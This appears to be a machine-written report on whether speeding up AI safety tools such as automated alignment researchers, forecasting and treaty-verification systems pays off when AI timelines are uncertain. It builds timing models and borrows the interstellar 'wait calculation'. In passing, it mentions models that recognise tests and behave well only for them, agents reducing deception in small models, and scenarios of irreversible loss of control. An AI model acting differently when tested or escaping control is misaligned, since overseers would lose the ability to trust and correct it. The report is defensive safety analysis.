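# How errors about AI timelines affect the value of speeding up safety tools

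## The objection and the terms it uses

Some people who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI try to lower the risk by building AI systems that do safety research, forecast events or help rivals check that each side is keeping an agreement. They try to get these systems into use sooner than ordinary commerce would. How much good this does depends on when AI will become dangerous and when the tools would have become available anyway, and nobody knows either date. According to one objection, the effort achieves nothing regardless of when those dates fall.

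A small team might want to build an automated safety-research assistant, a system that picks a promising line of work, runs the experiments and writes up the results while people check it. Parts of such an assistant already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had groups of five AI agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and tried again for up to 48 hours. Experienced researchers had proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. All ten faults also had benchmarks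 for measuring progress, which much safety research lacks.

The team's assistant would go further than this, and OpenAI has a target date for something like it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company reached its goal of a "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same system could work on safety. Suppose OpenAI hits that date and the team could have its own assistant running a year earlier, in March 2027.

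The objection to speeding up a safety tool can be made whether AI that could cause a catastrophe arrives late or early. The redundancy objection is that if such AI arrives late, in 2035 say, safety researchers will have had OpenAI's system for seven years by then, and it won't matter that the team's cruder one came out in 2027. The lateness objection is that if such AI arrives early, in January 2027, the team's tool will still come out two months too late. In either case, the team could have spent the year on something else.

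Coordinal Research, a start-up that sought funding in 2025 to automate safety research, called its project a bet on short timelines and expected some people to find it premature. The founders wrote that nobody can time an exponential perfectly and that "you are either too early or too late". An objector would agree with that, but the founders meant that it is better to be too early, because integrating AI into safety work takes time and a team that waits for the right model will start too late.

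### Safety tools, and why a few months might matter

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the general case for speeding up safety tools and sort the tools by function. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

Tools for judgement help people see a danger coming and think clearly about it. They include forecasting systems, fact-checking systems, and systems that grade other AI systems for truthfulness. AI that helps with philosophy is included because a subtle moral error could also end in catastrophe.

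Coordination tools help groups reach agreements that benefit all of them. A negotiation system could try out far more possible deals than human delegates have time for. A verification system could inspect a rival's data centre, confirm that the rival is keeping a treaty and reveal nothing else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that a small clique might use such tools to take and hold power, and that technology for making binding commitments might set off a race to extort.

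The remaining group consists of tools for specific risks, including the safety-research assistant. Others in the group protect AI models from theft or screen for pathogens that could start a pandemic.

A *safety tool* in this report is any AI application that lowers the risk of catastrophe, or anything such an application needs. These needs include datasets, benchmarks, interfaces that cautious officials will agree to use, and scaffolds, which are the prompts and software around a model that make it better at a task without retraining it. The team in the example might do best to collect the working notes of good safety researchers for a later model to learn from, instead of building an assistant.

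Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim that even a small speed-up can matter a great deal, because it may reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy appear. Their main example is the automation of AI research. If AI companies automate capabilities research in June and safety research in December, models improve at machine speed for six months while safety work proceeds at human speed. Automating safety research eight months earlier would reverse the order and give safety work a two-month head start. They add that when AI is improving fast, a lot of progress happens in a short time. In a podcast interview about the essay, Vaintrob imagined a suite of treaty-negotiating tools due for its next improvement in a month, and argued that having that improvement now could be a huge gain if the negotiators already faced serious problems.

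The same essay concedes that it is hard to imagine anyone moving a key application forward by decades, because markets supply valuable applications fairly soon after they become feasible. It suggests that the possible speed-up may be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for those that buyers neglect or few people have thought of. The objection applies here, because if the date of the danger is uncertain by decades and the speed-up is a year, the effort seems to need a lot of luck.

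### The dates

A *timeline* is how long it will be until AI has transformative or dangerous capabilities. It means little unless the speaker names the milestone. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge once climbers are in it. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Someone who forecasts the automation of all remote office work may give a different year without disagreeing with Ord. A *timeline distribution* is the probabilities a person gives to the possible dates, instead of one best guess. Ord's is very wide, with its midpoint at 2038.

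The *critical period* is the time during which having the tool can change whether a catastrophe happens. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, finds it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine whether AI turns out very well or very badly. Different tools can have different critical periods. For example, screening for pathogens starts to matter when AI first lets an amateur make a pandemic virus, which could happen well before or well after any AI could escape human control. A single "date of the danger" is therefore shorthand for the date that applies to the tool in question.

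The *default arrival date* is when the tool would be available and in use if nobody made a special effort. Being in use is the harder condition to meet because, as Vaintrob observes, the underlying capability often exists months before anyone has turned it into an application people can use.

The *speed-up* is how much earlier than its default arrival date the tool becomes available because of the effort. It is smaller than one might guess from the team's lead over today's products, because other people react to the team's work. If a company drops its own assistant after seeing the team's, the team has displaced work as well as added it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses this worry.

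Finally, the *gap* is the default arrival date minus the start of the critical period. It is positive when the tool would by default arrive after the critical period begins. In the example, the default arrival date is March 2028. If the critical period begins in March 2035, the gap is minus seven years, and the tool arrives in time without the team's work. If it begins in January 2027, the gap is plus fourteen months, and the tool still arrives too late even if the team speeds it up by twelve months. The team's work changes whether the tool arrives before the critical period only if the gap is between zero and twelve months.

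### The premises

With these terms the objection becomes a short argument.

1. If nobody makes a special effort, companies or stronger general-purpose models will still supply the tool, at its default arrival date.
2. A special effort can bring that date forward by months, or at most by a few years.
3. If the critical period begins after the default arrival date, the tool is there in time without the effort, and the speed-up changes nothing (redundancy).
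4. If the critical period begins before even the accelerated tool arrives, the tool comes too late to help, and the speed-up again changes nothing (lateness).
5. The critical period is very unlikely to begin in the short interval between the accelerated date and the default date.
6. So the effort almost certainly changes nothing.

Much of the support for this objection comes from people who favour the work. In the interview with Vaintrob, the host, Fin Moorhouse, asked about someone who spent heavily on special computer designs for science in the early days of personal computing, when they could have waited five years and bought the same power cheaply. Moorhouse suggested that AI may be worse in this respect, because general models trained on more and more computing power keep replacing specialised systems. Vaintrob agreed that the effect of an effort should fade after a while. The essay's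 appendices give the example of deep learning, which made the earlier generation of automated translation tools obsolete. Hobbhahn wants safety researchers to start automating their work at once, but expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to supersede almost all of the preparation.

On lateness, Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes very seriously the possibility that capable automated safety researchers will exist but have too little time. AI companies might put most of their early automated labour into making AI more capable. Each advance could then speed up the next, leading to catastrophe before the safety work catches up. Neither Carlsmith nor Hobbhahn concludes that the effort is pointless, and Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard at it.

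The argument also depends on assumptions that are not in the list. It treats a tool as either in time or useless. If the critical period begins in January 2027, the team's assistant arrives two months into it. If the period lasts three years, the top of Hobbhahn's range, safety researchers would have the assistant for 34 of the 36 months, yet the objector treats it as worthless. The objector also gives full value to any assistant that is available on the first day of the period, whether it has been in use for a week or for seven years. Carlsmith argues that even if someone is bound to have a capable automated researcher before control is lost, how early they have it can matter a lot, because that determines how much research it can do.

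The objector also assumes that all of the tool's value lies inside the critical period. Suppose again that the danger comes in 2035. Under the redundancy objection, whatever the assistant finds out in 2027, and whatever better tools people build with its help, must make no difference by then, because the rest of the world will have caught up long before. But Vaintrob values near-term applications largely for their effect on later ones. Hobbhahn makes a related point about sequence. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, so researchers need ways to detect or reduce that awareness before they can rely on tests of its aims.

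The remaining assumption is that OpenAI's date stays fixed when the date of the danger changes. The objector moved the danger from 2035 to January 2027 but kept the same default arrival date, which is why the long timeline has seven years to spare. Yet progress in AI drives both dates. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to bring about a loss of human control could also do safety research at the level of the best human experts. If no such AI exists until 2035, the most likely reason is that progress was slower than OpenAI hopes, and in that case its automated researcher may have been delayed too. The objection requires each year of delay in the danger to take a full year off the gap.

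### Two mistakes about the danger

Whether a safety tool is redundant or late depends on when the danger actually begins. A team deciding what to build can only estimate that date, and its estimate may be too early or too late.

If a team expects the danger too early, it may plan for 2027 when nothing decisive happens until 2035. It will have favoured work that produces results quickly, such as a scaffold built for the models available at the time, and this is the kind most open to the charge of redundancy. It will also have passed over slower projects that it had time to finish. Ord nearly made this mistake when he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about the risks of human extinction and collapse, because he thought general AI might be too close. There was time, and people now working on those risks tell him that the book inspired them.

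A team that expects the danger too late might, for example, plan for 2035 and face it in 2027. It has spent the time training students, building datasets and waiting for better models, and it has nothing in use. The lateness objection then applies to work that a team in more of a hurry might have finished. Ord warns governments about this mistake with the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

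The gap depends on both when the danger begins and when the tool arrives, so a team can also predict the first date correctly and be wrong about the second. If OpenAI finished its automated researcher in March 2027, a year ahead of its target, the team's speed-up would shrink to zero on every timeline, however accurately the team had predicted the start of the danger.

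## When a speed-up changes the outcome: a timing model

According to premise 5 of the objection, the critical period is very unlikely to begin between the accelerated date and the default date. A little arithmetic is enough to test this claim about probabilities. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are round assumptions, not forecasts.

### The band between redundant and late

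D is the tool's default arrival date, C is the start of the critical period, and s is the speed-up, all in years. The effort moves the tool's arrival from D to D − s. The gap, X, is D − C.

The simplest version keeps the objector's assumption that a tool is either in time for the first day of the critical period or useless. The speed-up then changes the outcome only if the tool would have missed that day by default and makes it with the team's help:

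0 < X ≤ s

If s is half a year, a tool due three months after the danger begins has a gap of three months, which falls in this band. The redundancy objection applies when the gap is zero or less, and the lateness objection applies when it is greater than s. The objector is right about both cases but gives no figure for the band between them.

In the model, the team gets credit only for bringing the tool forward by s years, however much good the tool does. Ord gives the general reason in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If an invention is bound to happen anyway, making it happen sooner only changes its date. Ord thinks this is probably true of farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

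Moving a date can still change whether a remedy arrives before the danger or after it. Sandberg gives encryption as a current example in *Differential Technology Development*. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are trying to put resistant encryption in place before anyone has one. In the model's terms, D is the date the new encryption is in use, and C is the date a quantum computer can break the old kind. Moving either date by a few months could change the outcome if the two are close together, but not if they are decades apart.

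### How likely the band is

Suppose that D and C each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, so each date has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling within five years of its average. Suppose also that the speed-up is half a year and the average gap is zero, so the tool is equally likely to come before or after the danger begins.

If the two dates are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, 25 + 25 = 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.1 years. The chance that the gap lies between zero and half a year is then about 2.8%. The tool is in time without the speed-up in 50% of cases, and late even with it in the remaining 47%. This is close to what the objector had in mind.

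But the dates are not independent, because progress in AI drives both. Suppose each date depends on a shared part, the general pace of AI, and a separate part. For the tool, the separate part might be how long users take to trust it. For the danger, it might be how long AI companies' safeguards hold. If the shared part has a standard deviation of about 4.7 years and each separate part has a standard deviation of about 1.6 years, each date still has a standard deviation of about five years, but the correlation between the dates is about 0.9.

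Subtracting one date from the other removes the shared part. The variance of the gap falls to 25 + 25 − 2 × 0.9 × 25 = 5, and its standard deviation falls to about 2.2 years. The chance of landing in the band rises to 8.8%, about three times the chance when the dates are independent. Doubling the speed-up to a year nearly doubles both chances, to 5.6% if the dates are independent and 17.3% if they are correlated.

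This is why an error about the calendar matters less than it seems to. Suppose a team expects the danger in December 2027 and the tool, by default, in March 2028. Its half-year speed-up would bring the tool in by September 2027, three months ahead of the danger. If AI then progresses more slowly than anyone expected and both dates slip by four years, the team was badly wrong about the year, but the gap is still three months and half a year is still enough to close it. (This assumes that the lead survives a four-year wait, which it may not.)

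Speeding up a tool that tends to come late is less likely to matter if the tool's arrival date is correlated with the date of the danger. Suppose a treaty-verification system would arrive on average six years after it is first needed, because it depends on special hardware and on the trust of rival governments. If the two dates are independent, the danger may happen to come late while the system comes on schedule. The system is then in time about a fifth of the time even without the speed-up, and the half-year speed-up has a 2.0% chance of mattering. With a correlation of 0.9, that chance falls to 0.3%, and the system is late in more than 99% of cases. When the same progress drives both dates, a slow decade for AI delays the danger and the system together, so the gap stays at about six years. Correlation also makes the speed-up less useful for a tool that tends to come six years early, because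 the tool is then almost always in time anyway.

With these assumptions, correlation raises the chance that the speed-up matters if the tool is late by less than about four years on average, and lowers it if the tool is later than that. A research assistant built on the latest models probably has a high correlation with the danger and a small average gap. A verification system may well have a large gap, but if its pace depends more on diplomacy and chip manufacturing than on AI, its correlation is lower, and a long timeline would give it time to catch up.

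Even at 8.8%, the effort usually doesn't change the outcome. But if the tool would prevent a catastrophe, an 8.8% chance of making a difference is a large effect for half a year of lead. A wide timeline distribution is not enough to support premise 5. An objector would have to show that the average gap between the two dates is large, or that the dates are only weakly correlated.

### A danger that lasts

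The simplest version suits a danger that comes all at once. The wiki entry *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. A state risk comes from remaining in a state and grows with the time spent there, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which would favour the strict rule that the tool must be there at the start. But an AI system already in use can also cause a disaster on any day, and a tool that arrives late still protects against that kind of danger for the remaining days.

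Let the critical period last L years, from C to C + L. The effort gives people the tool for an extra stretch of time, from D − s to D. What they gain is the part of that stretch that lies inside the critical period:

gain = min(D, C + L) − max(D − s, C), or zero if this is negative

Suppose a tool would by default arrive one year into a two-year critical period. Under the strict rule, speeding it up by half a year has no value, because the tool still arrives after the period begins. Under the overlap rule, the speed-up gains the full half-year, because people have the tool for 18 months of the period instead of 12. Under the same rule, the team's work on the research assistant in the earlier example gains a full year, because people have the assistant for 34 months of a three-year critical period instead of 22.

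A speed-up now helps whenever the gap is between zero and L + s. With a two-year period (L) and a half-year speed-up (s), that range is two and a half years, five times as wide as before. The table shows the chance that a half-year speed-up helps, again with each date uncertain by five years.

| Average gap | Correlation of the dates | Tool needed on the first day | Two-year critical period |
|---|---|---|---|
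| 0 years | 0 | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| 0 years | 0.9 | 8.8% | 36.8% |
| 6 years | 0 | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| 6 years | 0.9 | 0.3% | 5.5% |

The last column counts any gain, even a few days at the edge of the period. In the most favourable row, the average gain, including cases with no gain, is about 1.8 months out of a possible six.

The overlap rule also treats every month of the danger as equally bad, but some months may be much worse than others. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. Gan takes the takeoff's length and its 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the danger rises with capability, and capability rises fastest at the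 end, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

Under Gan's formulas, about 3% of the danger falls in the first six months of the takeoff and about 89% in the last six. If a monitoring system reduces the danger only while it is running, having it for the last six months is worth about thirty times as much as having it for the first six. A tool that misses the first year of this takeoff misses only about a ninth of the danger. These figures follow from a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

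Sandberg gives a reason to expect the opposite for some tools. Security added to a finished system often does little, because earlier design choices have ruled out the good options. A verification scheme that AI companies could have built into their data centres in 2027 might be almost useless if it arrives after the data centres are built. For a tool like this, the strict rule may be more accurate even if the danger lasts for years.

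### Where the most dangerous stretch may lie

The timing and length of the critical period depend on how much safety work AI needs at each level of capability. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) expresses this as a "safety tax", the amount people must spend on safety, as a share of what they spend on capabilities, for the technology to stay safe. At a tax of 10%, developers must spend ten dollars on safety for every hundred they spend on capabilities.

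For some problems, the tax almost disappears after someone finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, deal with noise in a signal and take very few resources to use. For other problems the tax continues, as in computer security, where each new layer of technology brings new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for most dangerous technologies to peak somewhere between weak and mature. A weak technology can do little harm, so it needs little safety work. When a technology is mature, the safety research is complete and only the ongoing safety measures take resources. In between, the research takes resources as well.

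The height of the peak probably matters most. A tax that never goes above 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while a tax of a thousand times capabilities spending would take extraordinary coordination. Cotton-Barratt then considers how suddenly the peak comes and how long it lasts. Just after a large jump in capability, almost all new work may have to go into safety for a while. A tool that makes safety work cheaper has to be ready before such a jump, and this requirement is close to the strict rule. If the peak is long and gradual, a tool can arrive partway through and still lower the tax for the rest of it. But a long peak is also more dangerous, because people may be less willing to keep paying.

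For AI, Cotton-Barratt puts the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, meaning AI somewhat or considerably better than people at research and strategic planning. The argument is roughly that systems about as capable as people would find it hard to build an independent base of power, since AI companies control the hardware and are looking for misbehaviour. By the time systems are much stronger, researchers and their AI assistants should have worked out most of the theory of supervising them. Between these stages, AI may speed up some kinds of research enormously and others hardly at all. If it speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, the tax rises when people are least able to do the extra safety work.

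This is a guess about the shape of a curve, and Cotton-Barratt admits that it could be wrong. For example, there could be more than one peak, and some safety work may be impossible to start before AI reaches a certain level. If the guess is about right, it helps the case for speeding up safety tools. The first AI able to do expert safety research would appear before the worst of the danger, so the average gap for a research assistant might be close to zero or even negative. But the worst of the danger might still follow soon after. In Gan's scenario, AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in three months, so a tool six months behind the frontier would miss that period.

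### A head start that shrinks

The model so far treats a tool as something people either have or lack, but real tools come in versions. If a team releases a research assistant a year earlier than anyone else would have, it may still be ahead when it releases the third version. Its work can then matter even though the first version would have existed in time anyway. How much it matters depends on how fast the lead disappears.

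Suppose the lead starts at s months and has a half-life of h months. After t months, it is s × ½^(t/h) months. A 12-month lead with a 12-month half-life shrinks to six months in one year, three months in two years and 1.5 months in three years.

As before, assume the effort moves the assistant's release from March 2028 to March 2027. If the danger begins in March 2029, the effort is redundant under the strict rule, because the assistant would have existed for a year by then without it. If the lead decays instead, the tools in use on that date are still three months further ahead than they would otherwise have been. If the danger begins in March 2035, only about a day and a half of the lead remains, and in practice the objector is right.

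The half-life matters as much as the size of the original lead. Three years after release, a 12-month lead with a half-life of six months has shrunk to less than a week, while one with a half-life of 24 months is still more than four months. A team that expects its lead to vanish quickly therefore needs an accurate forecast of when the danger will begin, whereas an error of two or three years does much less harm if the lead lasts.

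Forethought's appendices to its essay on safety tools describe two ways that leads shrink. If companies respond to a charity's work on a tool by cutting back their own, the tool gradually returns towards its original schedule unless the charity keeps paying. Automation can also make early work trivially easy to repeat once costs have fallen. Both effects may take time, perhaps a year or two for the market response. They are weaker for tools that few customers want and for work that AI will be slow to take over, such as work that needs human input or experiments on living things.

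A lead might also grow for a while. An early negotiation tool could attract users, whose negotiations supply data for a better tool, which attracts more users. The appendices list this as one of two ways a speed-up can be worth having, while noting that the growth cannot go on forever. The other is for the speed-up to arrive at a crucial time, in which case it hardly matters that the lead vanishes soon afterwards. Forethought says a scaffold can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as it was in use during the critical period or people used it to produce training data faster.

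The arithmetic shows that redundancy sets in gradually, and within a few years for many plausible half-lives. It does not establish the half-life of any real tool. The appendices list reasons why a lead might fade or last, but they give no measurements.

### Work the tool does before the danger

A research tool starts producing results as soon as people use it. Chen and colleagues ran agents at the AI company Anthropic that were already reducing deception in small models in 2026, well before any critical period that Ord or Carlsmith describes. Anthropic explains that progress on such faults still depends on human researchers' time, because they have to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works in new situations. An agent can train a small model on a single chip in about 30 minutes and then try something else.

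If research results last, a speed-up adds to them no matter when the danger comes. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from every later AI system. A month of research at a lab's ordinary level cuts all future danger by 8.3%. Suppose a tool arrives six months sooner and does as much safety research in that time as the lab ordinarily would, all before the 18-month takeoff begins. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to about 56%, whereas under the strict rule those six months would have no value.

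That figure depends almost entirely on the 8.3%, which nobody has measured. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause for safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is the risk the AI Futures Project expects under strict outside assessment. If safety research is half as productive and the starting risk is the same, the extra half-year lowers the risk to about 66%. The starting risk is also high compared with surveys of AI researchers, which Gan notes give a median of 5% to 10%.

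The same model shows why starting safety research on the first day of a takeoff may not be enough. Gan considers limiting the danger in any one month to about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe. To meet that limit, safety research would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would be with no safety knowledge. Even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2. A lab that starts on the first day of an 18-month takeoff would have almost no time left for anything else. A tool that doubled the productivity of safety research would cut the minimum to 8.6 months, but it would save time only once researchers had it.

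Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks when a lab should do its safety work if that work uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Under the paper's main assumptions, the lab should do more of it early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of what follows. This conclusion can fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. Gan's main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models grow stronger, but a method that stops a small model from lying may not work on a much larger one.

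Suppose an AI research assistant arrives in March 2027 instead of March 2028, and the danger arrives in March 2035. If the assistant does the same amount of research every year, the extra year adds a seventh to its total output by then. If each year's version does twice as much as the last, the extra year adds less than half a percent. So for a research tool, the redundancy objection depends on whether later AI will redo the early work in a few days. The objection has less force if later research has to build on the early results, or if those results persuade people to change course while they still can.

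### When the effort brings the danger closer

A system that can run safety experiments can probably run other experiments too. If the team's scaffold helps AI companies to build stronger models, the danger will begin sooner. Let d be the amount of time by which the effort brings the danger forward. The tool arrives at D − s and the danger at C − d, so the team has gained only the difference, s − d. Under the strict rule its work now helps only if

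0 < X ≤ s − d

If speeding up a tool by six months also brings the danger one month closer, the net speed-up is five months. With an average gap of zero and a correlation of 0.9, this lowers the chance that the speed-up matters from 8.8% to 7.4%. If the effort brings the danger closer by more than it speeds up the tool (d > s), it can do harm even when judged only by whether the tool arrives in time, because a tool that would have arrived just before the danger now arrives just after it.

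The size of d varies with the tool. Forethought's appendices argue that negotiation tools and others far from core AI research have little effect on timelines. Such tools might shorten timelines by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, but they might also lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Methods for automating research in one field may carry over to another, so a team building a safety-research assistant has more reason to worry about d than a team building a treaty negotiator.

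Subtracting d from s leaves out some of the harm of bringing the danger forward. If the danger comes a month sooner, everyone preparing for it loses a month, including lawmakers, other safety researchers and people working on verification. The appendices compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the rest of the world would have been if the danger had come later. On Gan's assumptions, losing a month of ordinary safety research raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. To justify bringing the danger a month closer, a tool would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least that much.

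Faster progress can also shorten the critical period. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, people have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety research before stronger ones replace them. Suppose again that a tool arrives one year into a two-year critical period and so covers half of it. If faster progress cuts the period to one year and the tool would still arrive one year after C by default, it has to arrive half a year sooner to cover half of the period.

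When s and d are equal in the timing model, the tool and the danger both arrive earlier by the same amount, so their order and the gap between them stay the same. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a case like this, in which science, technology, institutions and moral attitudes all reach each stage a year early. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as that of an asteroid strike, people swap a year at today's quality of life for a year at the final one, which may be far better. If a dangerous invention causes the end, the end also comes a year early, and people lose a year.

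*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a counterargument, a model in which faster science strengthens defence relative to attack. Large organisations get every new capability first and use the defensive ones. Small groups are the attackers, and they get each capability some years later, so faster science leaves them further behind at any moment. With a lag of ten years, the large organisations' capabilities are 1.2 times those of the small groups if science grows by 2% a year, and 2.6 times if it grows by 10%. The advantage persists even if AI gives small groups some, but not all, of the newest capabilities immediately.

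This is a reason to worry less about d for a tool such as pathogen screening, where the danger comes from people with fewer resources than the defenders. It does not apply to loss of control, where the danger comes from the most advanced systems, which the large organisations run.

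## Whether it is better to wait for stronger AI to build the tools

Building the tool early may also waste money if stronger general-purpose models will supply it anyway, as premise 1 of the objection allows. If a model released in 2028 can build the team's research-assistant software in a week, the team will have paid a year's salaries for something it could soon have had for almost nothing. The same would be true of any safety tool that consists mostly of software.

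People who plan journeys to other stars have worked out the mathematics of a similar choice.

### The wait calculation

A ship that left for a nearby star today would be so slow that one launched centuries later could overtake it. The crew therefore has a reason to wait, and so does every later crew as long as ships keep getting faster. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap and shows that there is still a best time to leave.

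Suppose the trip would take T years at today's top speed, top speed grows at a continuous rate g per year, and a ship keeps the speed it leaves with. A crew that waits t years then has a trip of Te^(−gt) years, and it arrives this many years from now:

t + Te^(−gt)

Waiting one more year adds a year to the first term and takes about g times the length of the trip off the second. The crew gains by waiting as long as that saving is more than a year. Setting the derivative, 1 − gTe^(−gt), to zero gives the point at which the gain stops:

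Te^(−gt) = 1/g

So the crew should leave when the trip would take 1/g years. If the trip is already shorter than that, it should leave at once. Otherwise it should wait for (1/g) × ln(gT) years.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, the starting point is a ship that travels at 150 kilometres per second and takes 12,000 years to get there. With growth of 1.4% a year, Kennedy calculates that the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the trip would take 145 years.

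Kennedy's figures are consistent, even though 1/0.014 is about 71, not 145, because the 1.4% is growth in power. As Kennedy (2013) explains in a summary of the earlier paper, speed grows only with the square root of power. Speed therefore grows by about 0.7% a year, which makes 1/g about 144 years. Putting that and the 12,000-year trip into the formula gives a wait of 636 years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, takes the 1.4% as growth in speed, which would halve the length of the ideal trip.

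The exact departure date has little effect on the arrival date. Kennedy also gives a rougher plan in which the crew waits 690 years and travels for 100. They leave 55 years later than under the best plan but arrive only ten years later.

The rule also works for long computations. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) assume that the computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts today. For one that would take 41 months, it is best to wait a year and then buy a faster computer, which saves about three months overall.

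### How fast research is speeding up

To apply the rule to a safety tool, a team needs a figure for g. One candidate comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If, for illustration, research speed doubled at that pace and a team had to keep the model it started with, 1/g would be about 5.2 months. A project that would take 24 months with today's AI should then wait eight months, and it would finish 13 months from now.

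Doubling the length of the tasks a model can do doesn't necessarily double the speed of research. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that goes from eight-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks can take on more of a project, but the project may not take half as long, because experiments still need time to run and somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running.

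AI also helps with some parts of research much more than others. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A project that needs both can't go much faster than the people writing that code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that between June and October 2026 the length of task that AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

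A METR study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring research speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company as much.

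If research speed doubles every year, 1/g is about 17 months. The 24-month project should then wait a little under six months, but it would finish only one month sooner than if it started now. Any project that would take less than 17 months should start now. So even if a team had to use its first model for the whole project, the case for waiting would be weak for most projects of ordinary length.

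### Saving labour and saving time

A software project can switch to each new model as it comes out, unlike Kennedy's voyagers, who are stuck with the technology they leave with. A reader made this point in reply to Ethan Mollick's essay *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published on One Useful Thing, and added that a project already under way brings its datasets, tests and understanding of the problem to the new model.

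A team that always uses the latest model can never finish earlier by starting later. If it starts now, it will be just as fast next year as a team that starts then, and it will have less left to do. A project that would take N months at today's speed will take this team (1/g) × ln(1 + gN) months if it starts now. The table compares starting the 24-month project now with waiting eight months, assuming that switching models takes no time.

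| Research speed doubles every | Team starts | Project finishes | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | now | month 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3.6 months | in month 8 | month 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | now | month 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 12 months | in month 8 | month 18.9 | 10.9 |

Waiting therefore saves labour but delays the tool. When AI improves faster, the delay is shorter and the saving is larger. If research speed doubles every 3.6 months, the team that waits delivers the tool 2.6 months later but does 5.4 fewer months of work. If it doubles every year, the team delivers 3.8 months later and does 4.2 fewer months of work.

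Whether to wait depends on how likely the delay is to matter. In the timing model, with an average gap of zero and a correlation of 0.9, a delay of 2.6 months has about a 4% chance of making the tool miss the start of the danger. If the tool could prevent a catastrophe, removing that chance is well worth 5.4 months of a small team's labour. But good safety researchers are scarce, and they might reduce the risk more by spending those months on other work. When the average gap is many years in either direction, the delay makes almost no difference, so waiting looks much better.

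The table also leaves out what people learn by doing the work early. Mollick spent nearly a decade building teaching games and concludes that much of the effort could have waited, because AI could later do in minutes what had taken elaborate software. But Mollick also admits that those years of work made it possible to get AI to build a game. A reader of Centauri Dreams describes a similar case, a computation that ran for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have taken less than two hours on an old home computer. If the reader had waited to write the code, they would have learned nothing from it at the time. The reader adds that if everyone had waited for faster computers, nobody would have bought the slow ones, and the sales that funded better computers would have collapsed.

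The point about sales hardly applies to general models, because AI companies will keep improving them whether or not one safety team waits. It applies more to tools with few customers. If everyone who might build a treaty-verification system waits for someone else to build a stronger one, there may be no early users to report what inspectors and governments need.

### Research that AI could do later

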